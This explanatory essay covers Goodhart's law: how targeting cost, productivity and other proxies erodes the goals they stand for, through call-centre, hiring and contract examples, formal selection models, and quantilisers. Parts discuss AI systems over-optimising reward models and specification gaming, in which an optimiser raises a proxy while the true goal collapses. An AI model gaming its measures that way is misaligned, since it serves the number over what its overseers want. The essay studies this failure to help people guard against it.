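# How optimising cost, productivity and other proxies destroys the value they stand for

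## What a proxy is and how it becomes a target

A call centre exists to solve its callers' problems. Its manager can't easily tell whether it does, because a call counts as finished whether the caller hangs up satisfied or in despair. The manager can see the wage bill and the number of calls, and can divide the first by the second to get the cost per call. Most large organisations use numbers like this to guide their decisions, and doing so sometimes damages what the numbers stand for. Researchers in economics, psychology, management and, more recently, machine learning study how this happens.

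The *goal* is what the person or organisation wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here, the goal is to solve callers' problems. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as cost per call. A proxy becomes a *target* once someone attaches rewards, penalties or decisions to it. Cost per call is only a proxy if head office just reads it in a monthly report, but it becomes a target if the site with the lowest cost gets to keep its contract.

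*Efficiency* is measured output divided by measured input, and cost per call is the inverse of that ratio. The ratio leaves out any output that nobody measures. Suppose a call centre spends £4,000 a day answering 1,000 calls, at £4 each, and its agents solve the caller's problem in 80 per cent of them. Management then cuts the time allowed per call, so the same staff answer 1,250 calls at £3.20 each, and efficiency rises by a quarter. But if the hurry lowers the share of solved problems to 60 per cent, the centre solves 750 problems a day instead of 800, and each solved problem costs £5.33 instead of £5. Some of the extra 250 calls may come from people ringing back because nobody helped them the first time, and each repeat call lowers the average cost per call. Cost per solved problem would be a better measure, though it is still a proxy, since somebody has to decide when a problem counts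 as solved.

The last term is *optimisation pressure*, which means how hard someone pushes a proxy, for example how many options they search or how large a reward they offer. Long Finance's *Hard performance targets* describes a financial-services call centre that monitored the number of calls and sent hourly reminders to staff who fell short. Hourly reminders exert far more pressure than a monthly report. Training an AI model applies even more. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that training a neural network means adjusting its parameters until a chosen number improves, so the measure is the target from the first step.

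### Why organisations use proxies

People use proxies because many goals are hard to measure directly. Some show their results too late to guide anyone. A school that wants its pupils to do well in life won't find out whether they did for thirty years. Other goals cost too much to check case by case, or have no natural unit. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that can stand in for phenomena nobody can measure directly, and Thomas and Uminsky argue that every metric is a proxy of this sort. Companies count clicks to learn what people like, school authorities look at test scores to judge who teaches well, and people who want to know about crime count arrests.

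Numbers also let people compare strangers. In *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) goes back to a 1792 proposal to mark all examination answers numerically, so that examiners could declare one candidate the best. The written marks could be inspected afterwards. In a passage quoted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, she moves almost at once to the next step, which is that if people can measure human performance, they can set targets for it and aim at them.

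Proxies also help people hold organisations to account. A minister cannot sit in every hospital ward, and a shareholder cannot listen to the calls, but both can read a figure and ask why it fell. Anyone arguing against targets has to consider what would provide this benefit instead. Accountability is also the use that relies most on the number. *Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005), which draws on literature from the British public sector, finds that organisations cite many reasons for measuring performance, but that control is the dominant one.

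### Where the warnings came from

Doubts about proxies predate the famous laws about them. In 1938 Clarence Ridley, who directed the American city managers' association, and his assistant Herbert Simon reviewed ways to evaluate city services from policing to libraries. According to *Holding accountability to account*, they concluded that quantitative measures were mostly inappropriate. Most services had several purposes, and evaluators had to judge how much each one counted because no calculation could settle it. Evaluators also couldn't tell whether one city did better than another because of effort and skill or because of easier conditions.

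V. F. Ridgway made the general case in a 1956 paper on the dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements. In a passage quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of "what gets measured gets managed"*, he calls measurements undoubtedly useful tools but objects to their indiscriminate use by people who do not know the side effects. Ness Labs thinks the managers' slogan in its title probably comes from the same paper. James R. Martin summarises Ridgway's cases, which cover single measures, sets of several measures and composite scores that blend many into one. Ridgway found harm to the organisation's overall performance in every group, so adding more measures did not reliably solve the problem.

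Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* reports his observation that staff are likely to read a measure as a definition of what is important in the job, even when managers introduce it purely for information. A call-centre agent who sees a chart of call lengths on the wall, for example, may conclude that she should keep her calls short. Formal rewards increase the pressure to treat the measure as a target, but some of that pressure may exist without them.

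The best-known warning came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for an intermediate target they might be able to manage more directly. Many chose the money supply, the cash and bank deposits in the economy, which statisticians define narrowly (M1) or broadly (M3). Each country tended to pick the version that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that some weakening was no surprise after the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74. But he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme in the very series the central banks had chosen.

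At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he stated this as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway joke and, by his own account, based it on limited empirical observation without deeper analysis, though people sometimes cite it as if it were a theorem. He later added that the authorities who set a target also like to show that they have met it, and may ignore any manipulation of the result that they notice.

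Also in 1975, the American management scholar Steven Kerr published an article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. A call centre does this when it wants problems solved but pays for short calls. Kerr's problem is slightly different from Goodhart's. The central banks' measure worked until they started targeting it, whereas Kerr's employer has been paying for the wrong thing all along. Kerr's remedy, which also differs, is for organisations to align rewards with the behaviour they want. This assumes that they can find something suitable to reward.

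Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed what is now called Campbell's law in the mid-1970s, though earlier versions go back to 1969. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should monitor. Goodhart's remark covers only the loss of information. Campbell's point about social processes is more serious, because people can safely ignore a useless number, but one that distorts teaching or policing does damage even if everyone has stopped believing it. He called his evidence predominantly anecdotal and limited the claim to the United States, though he suspected that it held more widely.

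The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from Strathern, not Goodhart. In *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin (1996) gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later Strathern, following him, wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is easier to remember, but it drops Goodhart's qualifications. He had written of a tendency, and of pressure, which comes in degrees, whereas her sentence, on its own, makes failure sound automatic and complete as soon as somebody sets a target. She is more careful in the next sentence, where she writes that the more people come to expect examination success, the worse the examination becomes at telling candidates apart. Later writers have divided the failures named after Goodhart into four variants, which do not all need the same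 remedy.

### Honest failures, and proxies that hold

Gaming, which means raising the measured number by means that do not serve the goal, is common, but these laws also cover proxies that fail while everyone behaves honestly. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives an example. Couples buy rings before they marry, and many have children afterwards, so sales of wedding rings in one year may well predict births a year or so later. Suppose a government that wants slower population growth restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the births happen anyway. The rings never caused the births, so the correlation held only as long as nobody interfered with it.

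Britain's own monetary trouble looks closer to this than to gaming. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank of England study, compared its equations' predictions with the later behaviour of the money stock. It found M1 out of line in only a few quarters, while total holdings of M3 grew persistently faster than predicted. It attributed this to a 1971 reform, known as competition and credit control, which had changed how the deposit banks behaved, whereas the equations described banks under the old rules. The failed forecasts did not prove that broad money had stopped mattering for inflation. In April 1976 the Chancellor, presenting his monetary policy to Parliament, said M3 had grown by 28 per cent in 1973, 13 per cent in 1974 and 8 per cent in 1975, and he blamed his predecessor's policy for inflation that long outlasted it (Hansard, 1976).

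Sometimes a proxy differs from its goal even before anyone tries to optimise it. Thomas and Uminsky retell a case from Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Several of the strongest made no medical sense, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records captured strokes only through billing codes, which depended on a patient seeing a doctor, having the tests and receiving the diagnosis. The model was therefore largely picking out people who use a lot of health care. Even with honest data, a hospital that used the model to offer preventive treatment could easily miss patients who rarely see a doctor.

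Proxies can still be useful. Campbell himself thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence; the trouble starts when the scores become the goal of the teaching. In Chicago, he noted, elaborate precautions surrounded the voting and very few surrounded the census, yet people trusted the census figures and suspected the votes, and he thought they were right. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while for a long time hardly any political decision had depended on the census, so few people had a reason to tamper with it. Cost per call is useful in the same way when nobody's bonus depends on it. If it jumps one week, the likely cause is something ordinary, such as a confusing letter sent to every customer, and the manager can find the letter by looking into the increase.

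Heavy use does not always make a measure unreliable either. Campbell considered the American cost-of-living index relatively immune to distortion, although governments relied on it, and wanted researchers to find out why. Economists have a partial answer for relationships like the ones Goodhart studied. Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships estimated under one policy cannot predict the results of another if people's behaviour depends on the policy, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. Steele regards Goodhart's law as more pessimistic, because Lucas's argument still allows for forecasts that use relationships a policy change would not alter and include how people will react. Call-centre managers would therefore need to consider what agents and callers will do once the target is in force before trusting last year's correlation between short calls and good service.

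### Two claims that need separate evidence

People arguing about targets and cost-cutting often mix two complaints. One is that a proxy becomes a worse guide to its goal when people are pressed to improve it. This applies to all proxies, including those chosen with good intentions. When a call centre replaces cost per call with a customer-satisfaction score, agents may start pleading with customers for top marks. If the claim is right, more pressure should do more damage, and changing the measure should help only while the new one still tracks the goal under the same pressure.

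The other, narrower complaint is that optimising for cost in particular leaves out how people feel, judge and are motivated. The accounts record wages and minutes, but not a caller's sense that someone listened or an agent's pride in untangling a difficult case. That would bias decisions in a predictable direction, even under mild pressure and with nobody gaming anything, because this month's figures include the saving but the loss is never recorded.

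Evidence for one complaint does not necessarily support the other. Goodhart's work on the money supply, for example, is not evidence about whether customers feel cared for. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to Kerr, comes closer to the narrower complaint. It argues that much of the accounting and control research after Kerr reduced reward systems to incentive pay and treated measurement and reward as enough to produce the behaviour a company wants, neglecting the other ways companies influence behaviour. This criticises what researchers chose to study but does not show that incentive pay does harm.

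A serious reply to the narrower complaint is that annoyed customers leave and discouraged staff resign, and both cost money. If those costs appear quickly and someone traces them to their cause, a broad enough cost account would include most of what the narrow one misses, and the mistake would be choosing cost per call as the measure. If they appear late, or in another department's budget, the manager who cut the calls short will still see a success.

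## How choosing by an imperfect measure loses the goal

A proxy can become a worse guide under pressure even if nobody cheats, nobody changes their behaviour and the measure has no bias. It is enough that someone looks through many options and takes the one with the best score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a one-line model:

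M = G + ξ

M is the measure, G is the goal, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy, the amount by which the measure overrates or underrates an option. Most of the paper assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, so the measure is as likely to overrate a bad option as a good one. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest M, say the top 10 per cent, and optimising harder means keeping a smaller share.

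Suppose a call centre gives 100 applicants a test. Half are able, which adds 10 points to their score. Half are lucky because the questions happen to suit them, which also adds 10 points. If luck is unrelated to ability, 25 applicants are both able and lucky, and they get the top scores. The centre hires these 25, who are all able, as it wanted, but also all lucky, compared with half of the applicants. If they sat a second test, half of them would lose the 10 points they got from luck, and their average would fall by 5. The centre chose people by their total score, so it selected for everything that raises the score, including the error due to luck.

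### When errors follow the normal curve

In the next example, ability and error each follow a normal curve, and test scores have a correlation of 0.7 with ability. In the model, this correlation equals 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε is the spread of the error divided by the spread of ability. A correlation of 0.7 means that ε is about 1, so the scores contain roughly as much error as ability.

The applicant with the highest test score out of 100 will, on average, score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. That person's ability will, on average, be only about 0.7 times as far above the mean, or 1.76 standard deviations, so an employer who expected ability as exceptional as the score will be disappointed. Still, an applicant picked at random would have average ability, and even an employer who could see ability directly would get only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

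Choosing from more applicants also helps. The top scorer among 1,000 applicants is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on the test and 2.3 above it in ability. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) points out that in this kind of model the gains in ability and error grow in fixed proportion. With a correlation of 0.7, about 49 per cent of every extra test point is ability and the rest is error, however many people apply. As more people apply, the gap between the top scorer's score and ability keeps widening, but their expected ability never falls.

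The popular slogan that a measure ceases to be good once it becomes a target therefore overstates what happens here, though the test does get worse at telling the selected people apart. Its correlation with ability is 0.7 among all applicants but only about 0.29 among the top 1 per cent of scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. A sensible employer might use the test to draw up a shortlist and then use something else to choose from it.

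In focus groups for *The Illusion of Competence*, a study of false performance at work, one manager described people who sound as if they can do the job until they are in it. The study treats this as a kind of behaviour, and some candidates surely do put on a show. But an employer who picks the best interview out of many would be disappointed to some extent even if every candidate were honest.

### When very large errors are common

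The result changes if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under the normal curve, as Thomas and Kwa explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. Under a normal curve, fewer than 1 per cent of the cases that lie 4 standard deviations above the mean also lie 5 above it. Because each further step is so rare, a very high score most likely combines a fair amount of ability with a fair amount of luck. Under a heavy tail, further steps are much less rare, and a very high score most likely comes from one enormous component. If the error has the heavier tail, that component is nearly always the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the same problem in the reward models that developers use to train AI systems.

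In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simplest cases, the goal runs from 0 to 1 and the error has no upper limit. How well selection works depends on how many times likelier a perfect option, with a goal of 1, is to clear the cut-off score than a worthless one, with a goal of 0. With normal errors, this ratio grows as the cut-off rises, so selection keeps working. With exponential errors, which have a somewhat thicker tail, the ratio stays the same once the cut-off is above 1. Raising the cut-off further then does nothing for the goal, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the *weak* form of Goodhart's law.

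With power-law errors, whose tail is thicker still, the perfect option's advantage shrinks as the cut-off rises. For the power law in their charts, the perfect option is about 30 per cent likelier than the worthless one to clear a cut-off of 10, but only about 2.5 per cent likelier to clear a cut-off of 100. As the cut-off rises, the average goal value of the selected options first increases, then drops sharply, and finally returns to what a random pick would give. This is the *strong* form, where more optimisation does harm by undoing the earlier gains. As long as the error is independent of the goal, the chooser still does no worse than picking at random.

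Among options that score above a cutoff, worse ones can even score higher on average than better ones. When errors follow a power law, those that exceed a threshold tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. A worthless option needs an error of at least 10 to reach a score of 10, and those that reach it score 16.7 on average. A perfect option needs an error of only 9, and those that reach 10 average 16, so comparing these averages would favour the worthless option.

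*A normative theory of luck* describes a parallel from management research, a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which exceptional success can indicate lower merit. Such success tends to happen where early wins make later ones more likely, so early luck can outweigh merit. A company that promotes whoever had the most successful year may be picking people for the market they happened to be in.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case with feedback. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what the program has already shown, and the measure underestimates this drift. Although the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the program, the version with the best measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The highest goal score of any version was 56,539. They call this evidence suggestive rather than compelling because the user is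 a simple mathematical model.

If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, very high scores mostly reflect real quality, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the measure becomes an excellent guide at the top. This may be quite common. *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* reports that in science, sport, music and other fields, a few people produce vastly more countable output than the rest, and that power laws are among the curves that best fit the distribution. Countable output is itself a proxy, but if real contributions are nearly as unequal, searching hard for the very best could be worthwhile even with a mediocre measure.

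### How selective is too selective?

As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that people who fear the strong form of Goodhart's law should select at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, they should select at least about the top 48 per cent, and with 0.99, at least about the top 14 per cent. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995, and hardly any measure of human performance comes close to that.

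These figures assume a goal with an upper limit and an independent error with a power-law tail. The theorem behind them holds for very small discrepancies, and the rule leaves out a constant that depends on the tail, so it gives only an order of magnitude. For the test with a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives 102 per cent, which would rule out any selection, although with normal errors the best of 100 was a very good hire. By the paper's rough criterion for normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 would allow selection down to about one option in 50 billion. When the goal also has a power-law tail, the harm starts much later, at around one option in four million in one of the paper's charts, whereas the rule sets the limit at one in 256.

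So the rule is worth following only where someone has reason to expect extreme errors, and it is hard to tell where that is. Such errors are rare in any sample, and nobody can calculate the gap between the measure and the goal without knowing the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list how to diagnose heavy-tailed errors as an open problem.

### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is the model's most doubtful assumption, because a measure's errors often differ between good and bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang include one example without this assumption, in which the worst options have the thickest error tails. In that example, selecting harder makes the expected goal worse without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same spread at every level of the goal.

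Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between the goal and the error more systematically. They first write G = M + ξ, which gives the discrepancy the opposite sign from the earlier paper, but their results return to M = G + ξ. They start with a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with the goal varying more than the error. As selection gets harder, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected options still goes to zero, but the expected goal rises without limit. They call this the *benign* form. Dependence changes how much the expected goal rises with each extra point on the measure, but does not stop it rising.

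Their second case combines a heavy-tailed error with a goal that can't fall below zero, and gives the largest errors to options with low goal values. Selecting harder then pushes the average goal towards zero, the worst possible value, so picking at random would do better. They call only this outcome "strong". By that definition, the earlier paper's strong case, where the goal only returns to its average, is weak.

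They also report that, for a fixed cut-off score, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. High scores are rarer under a lighter tail, so the same cut-off selects a smaller share of the options. Their formulas imply that, far enough out, the average value of the goal falls at the same rate as the share selected, however heavy the tail is.

Light tails alone also do not make hard selection safe, so the reassuring result for normal curves is narrower than it looks. A comment on Thomas and Kwa's post gives a counterexample. Suppose a test measures all applicants perfectly except those within one standard deviation of the average, for whom it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. An exceptional applicant gets her true score, while an ordinary one can score 6 by luck. Because there are far more ordinary applicants, nearly everyone at the very top is one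 of them with a large error, even though none of the errors has a heavy tail.

### Four variants, and the one the model covers

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures attributed to Goodhart's law into four variants. The hiring example shows the *regressional* variant, in which selecting on a measure also selects on its error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure.

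In the *extremal* variant, selection leads to options unlike any the chooser has seen, where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Suppose a retailer's shops range from 200 to 1,000 square metres and the bigger ones earn more, so it takes the biggest site on the market, at 8,000. It has no records of shops that size. The relationship between size and earnings may always have been curved, but too slightly to notice among small shops, or very large shops may be a different kind of business.

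The *causal* variant arises when someone intervenes to raise the measure instead of choosing by it. A company might notice that staff who attend optional training perform better, and make the training compulsory. Attendance rises but performance may not, because keenness led staff both to attend and to work well. Attendance also stops being a sign of keenness, since everyone now has to attend.

The *adversarial* variant, which includes most gaming in organisations, requires a second party with goals of its own. If a manager pays staff for every complaint they close, some will log one complaint as three. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the manager's incentive creates the problem from cases where someone who already has an agenda exploits a measure they know about.

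The M and G model with an independent error covers only the regressional variant, including its severe heavy-tailed version. If the error depends on the goal, the model can imitate some extremal failures, because the measure then goes wrong in particular regions. One critic of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions, which looks nothing like independent random noise. Replying to another reader, one of the post's two writers said they had set out to model the regressional variant, and called the extremal one more important overall.

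An organisation can fix one variant and still have another. In *Embedded Agency*, a paper on the theory of AI agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that the variants tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. That order may hold for a computer searching a space of plans. It is less convincing for a workplace, where the adversarial variant can appear at a low level of optimisation, because people can log one complaint as three for quite a small bonus.

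### What limits the damage

The simplest remedy for regressional error is to shrink each score towards the average before using it. If test scores have a correlation of 0.7 with ability and the errors are normally distributed, an applicant's expected ability, on the scale of the test, lies 49 per cent of the way from the mean to her score. An employer who makes this correction will no longer systematically overestimate the people they hire.

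Shrinking scores towards the average can change the ranking only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose ability has a variance of 1 across agents. A new agent scores 3 points above average on a handful of customer surveys, with an error variance of 3, and an experienced agent scores 1.5 above average on hundreds of surveys, with an error variance of 0.5. After shrinking, the new agent's expected ability is 0.75 above average and the experienced agent's is 1 above, so the ranking reverses.

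Shrinking a score by the right amount requires knowing how the errors behave. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the full calculation is often impractical, and that it can be trusted only if its assumptions allow for the way the world really is. When the error is heavy-tailed, the right percentage to shrink by changes with the score. Past some point, the employer should expect less as the score rises. For a similar reason, an investor should be wary of a fund that never has a bad month.

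Another remedy is to stop early, because in the strong form moderate selection captures most of the gain and the harm comes later. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents, called Goldilocks' Law. Under this law, however little information about the true goal gets through, some proxy improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. A safe amount of optimisation therefore exists, but a manager would still have to find it without observing the goal.

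Combining several measures can help, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average is as heavy-tailed as its worst component, so one absurd score can still rank a bad candidate first. They suggest using estimators from robust statistics. The simplest is the median, which limits the effect of a wild score from one of five interviewers.

The most developed proposal is the *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor described in a paper while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the paper. A quantiliser starts from a set of options that are safe on average, such as things people ordinarily do. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from, say, the top 10 per cent instead of taking the highest-ranked one.

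Suppose a company has 1,000 cost-saving proposals of the kind its managers normally make. One has a hidden fault that would cost £1 million but also makes its predicted saving the highest. The comparison of choices below uses invented but plausible savings.

| How the company picks | Average predicted saving | Chance of the faulty proposal | Expected hidden loss | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
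| At random from all 1,000 | £20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £1,000 | £19,000 |
| At random from the top 10% | £60,000 | 1 in 100 | £10,000 | £50,000 |
| At random from the top 1% | £80,000 | 1 in 10 | £100,000 | −£20,000 |
| The highest prediction | £90,000 | Certain | £1,000,000 | −£910,000 |

Picking from the top 10 per cent multiplies the expected hidden loss by 10, and Taylor proved that the increase can never be larger. For the top 1 per cent, the limit is 100 times. The company doesn't need to know which proposal is faulty, or whether any of them is, as long as the whole set is safe enough on average. Looking at fewer options offers similar protection. A manager who draws 100 of the 1,000 proposals at random and takes the best-looking one also has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the faulty one.

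*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the quantiliser's guarantee suits proxies that overrate options. If the proxy can underrate them instead, either plain imitation of past practice or full optimisation offers a better guarantee. Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, and they beat full optimisation of the proxy on all three. Compared with plain imitation, one quantiliser did much better at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of these, a pinball game in which the program learned from human demonstrations, was the only task where the guarantee applied.

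Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted set of options would come from, and how anyone would estimate its average error. They also worry that narrowing the share will seem to improve results until the method fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, a company that moved from the top 10 per cent to the top 1 per cent would see higher savings nine times out of ten. Repeated use also makes a disaster more likely. A company that took a one-in-100 risk 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

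When the errors are harmless, caution leads to a worse hire. In the hiring example with normal errors, picking at random from the top 10 per cent of scorers would give the call centre someone about 1.2 standard deviations above average in ability, compared with 1.76 for the top scorer.

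## How effort shifts away from what is not measured

The hiring test misled the employer because its scores contained error. A call centre's phone system counts calls with hardly any error, yet a bonus for each call can still do harm, because the count covers only part of the job. Agents who want the bonus will spend less time on whatever the system doesn't record, such as explaining a bill twice or warning colleagues about a confusing letter.

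### When tasks compete for attention

Economists treat this as a *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent, such as a worker, whose effort the principal cannot observe directly. The standard theory assumed that the worker had a single task, and dealt with how much risk her pay should carry in exchange for more effort. It did not explain well why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offered an explanation by modelling a worker with several tasks, so that a bonus also affects how she divides her attention among them.

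One of their examples is the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills being tested. Both sides could be right, since teachers might work harder overall and still teach less of what the tests leave out.

Suppose an employer can measure task 1 accurately and cannot measure task 2 at all. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for each unit of task 1 is then

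bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each task is worth to the employer. The fraction is the amount of task 2 the worker gives up for each extra unit of task 1, and it depends on her costs of effort. If the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

Suppose one more call is worth £5 to the call centre and one more minute of follow-up work is worth £2. If each extra call takes a minute away from follow-up, the best bonus is £3 a call, which is the £5 gained minus the £2 lost. If it takes away three minutes, the same calculation gives minus £1, a penalty for each call. Agents could easily avoid the penalty by taking fewer calls, so the centre should pay no bonus at all, even though it can count calls perfectly and each one is worth £5. If instead taking more calls made follow-up easier, and each call led to an extra half-minute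 of it, the best bonus would be £6.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and without those the job is worth nothing to her. The builder will willingly work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't care how he divides them. On a fixed fee, he therefore has no reason to object if she asks him to split his time sensibly. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so he spends all his hours on speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

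Few real builders would abandon all care for a tiny bonus. The model predicts that they would only because it assumes every hour of work is equally tiring. The more important assumption is that the builder does decent work without a bonus. If he did nothing without one, a fixed fee would buy nothing. The model also treats his willingness to work as constant, although payment itself can weaken it.

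Two patterns in real contracts fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that penalties or bonuses for finishing on time were common in commercial construction, where buyers could specify and check quality, but surprisingly rare in home renovation. They acknowledged another plausible explanation: homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void such a clause. They also cited research by Anderson and Schmittlein on why electronics firms employed their own sales staff in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor of in-house staff was how hard managers found it to measure each person's sales.

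In fast food, franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A franchisee has a stake in the restaurant's long-term value, and so has reason to look after things that this month's sales don't reflect. A salaried manager on a strong sales bonus would have much less reason to do so. Firms choose contracts for many reasons, and these comparisons show only which contracts they chose, not what happened to unmeasured work when a firm introduced a bonus.

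### Measures that point in the wrong direction

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that pay based on anything other than the employer's real objective will generally fall short of the best result, even when the worker does not mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) described measures by two properties: *risk*, the noise in the measure, and *distortion*, the mismatch between what it rewards and what creates value. Distortion is easiest to picture as an angle.

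Suppose a job has two tasks, and effort on each is equally valuable. On a chart with one task on each axis, value increases fastest along the diagonal. A measure that counts only the first task points along the first axis, 45 degrees away from value. Assume that effort on one task doesn't make the other harder, that the cost of effort on each task rises with the square of that effort, and that the measure has no noise. The best possible bonus then achieves cos²θ of the net gain from a perfect measure, where θ is the angle between the measure and value. At 45 degrees that is half. At 90 degrees the effort the bonus encourages adds no value, so the best bonus is zero.

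Even a faint signal from the neglected task helps a lot. If the measure gives the second task a third of the weight of the first, the angle shrinks to about 27 degrees and the share rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A call counter has little risk but a lot of distortion. A supervisor's overall impression of an agent may have much less distortion but more risk, so the better basis for pay depends on how much risk and distortion each measure has.

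In this simple version a well-chosen bonus never does harm, because the worker does nothing on the second task with or without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder would have willingly taken care of the details, but the bonus drew him away from them. An employer therefore needs to know whether staff already do the unmeasured work unprompted, and whether the measured work takes time from it. If both are true, a bonus on a partial measure can leave the employer worse off than a flat wage.

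### What happens to the attributes a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a related problem that doesn't involve wages. A person cares about several attributes of the world and gives the work to a machine whose proxy includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level. The mathematics would be the same for a department with a list of targets.

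Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

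In the best possible state, each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. The table shows one possible version of the example, in which no attribute can fall below zero and diversity and well-being start high. In the intermediate rows, these two shrink in proportion.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7.35 | 4 | 17.4 |
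| Early | 4 | 4.5 | 5.05 | 6.19 | 8.5 | 19.7 |
| Later | 6 | 6 | 3.35 | 4.10 | 12 | 19.4 |
| Nearly finished | 7 | 7 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 14 | 16.0 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well, because revenue is so low that raising it takes little from anything else. Most of the damage comes late, and in the last step total value falls by nearly 12 per cent while the proxy rises by 1 per cent. Anyone watching only the proxy would see steady progress from the first row to the last.

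Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the optimisation settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If diversity, for example, were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, put the freed resources into revenue and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled. They note that this result is unsurprising and not necessarily bad, because the gains in revenue and engagement may outweigh the losses.

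Their second theorem gives two conditions under which total value will fall below any chosen level. First, for any given level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a *compact* set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. This tends to hold when each increase in an attribute brings less benefit, or takes more resources, than the last. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

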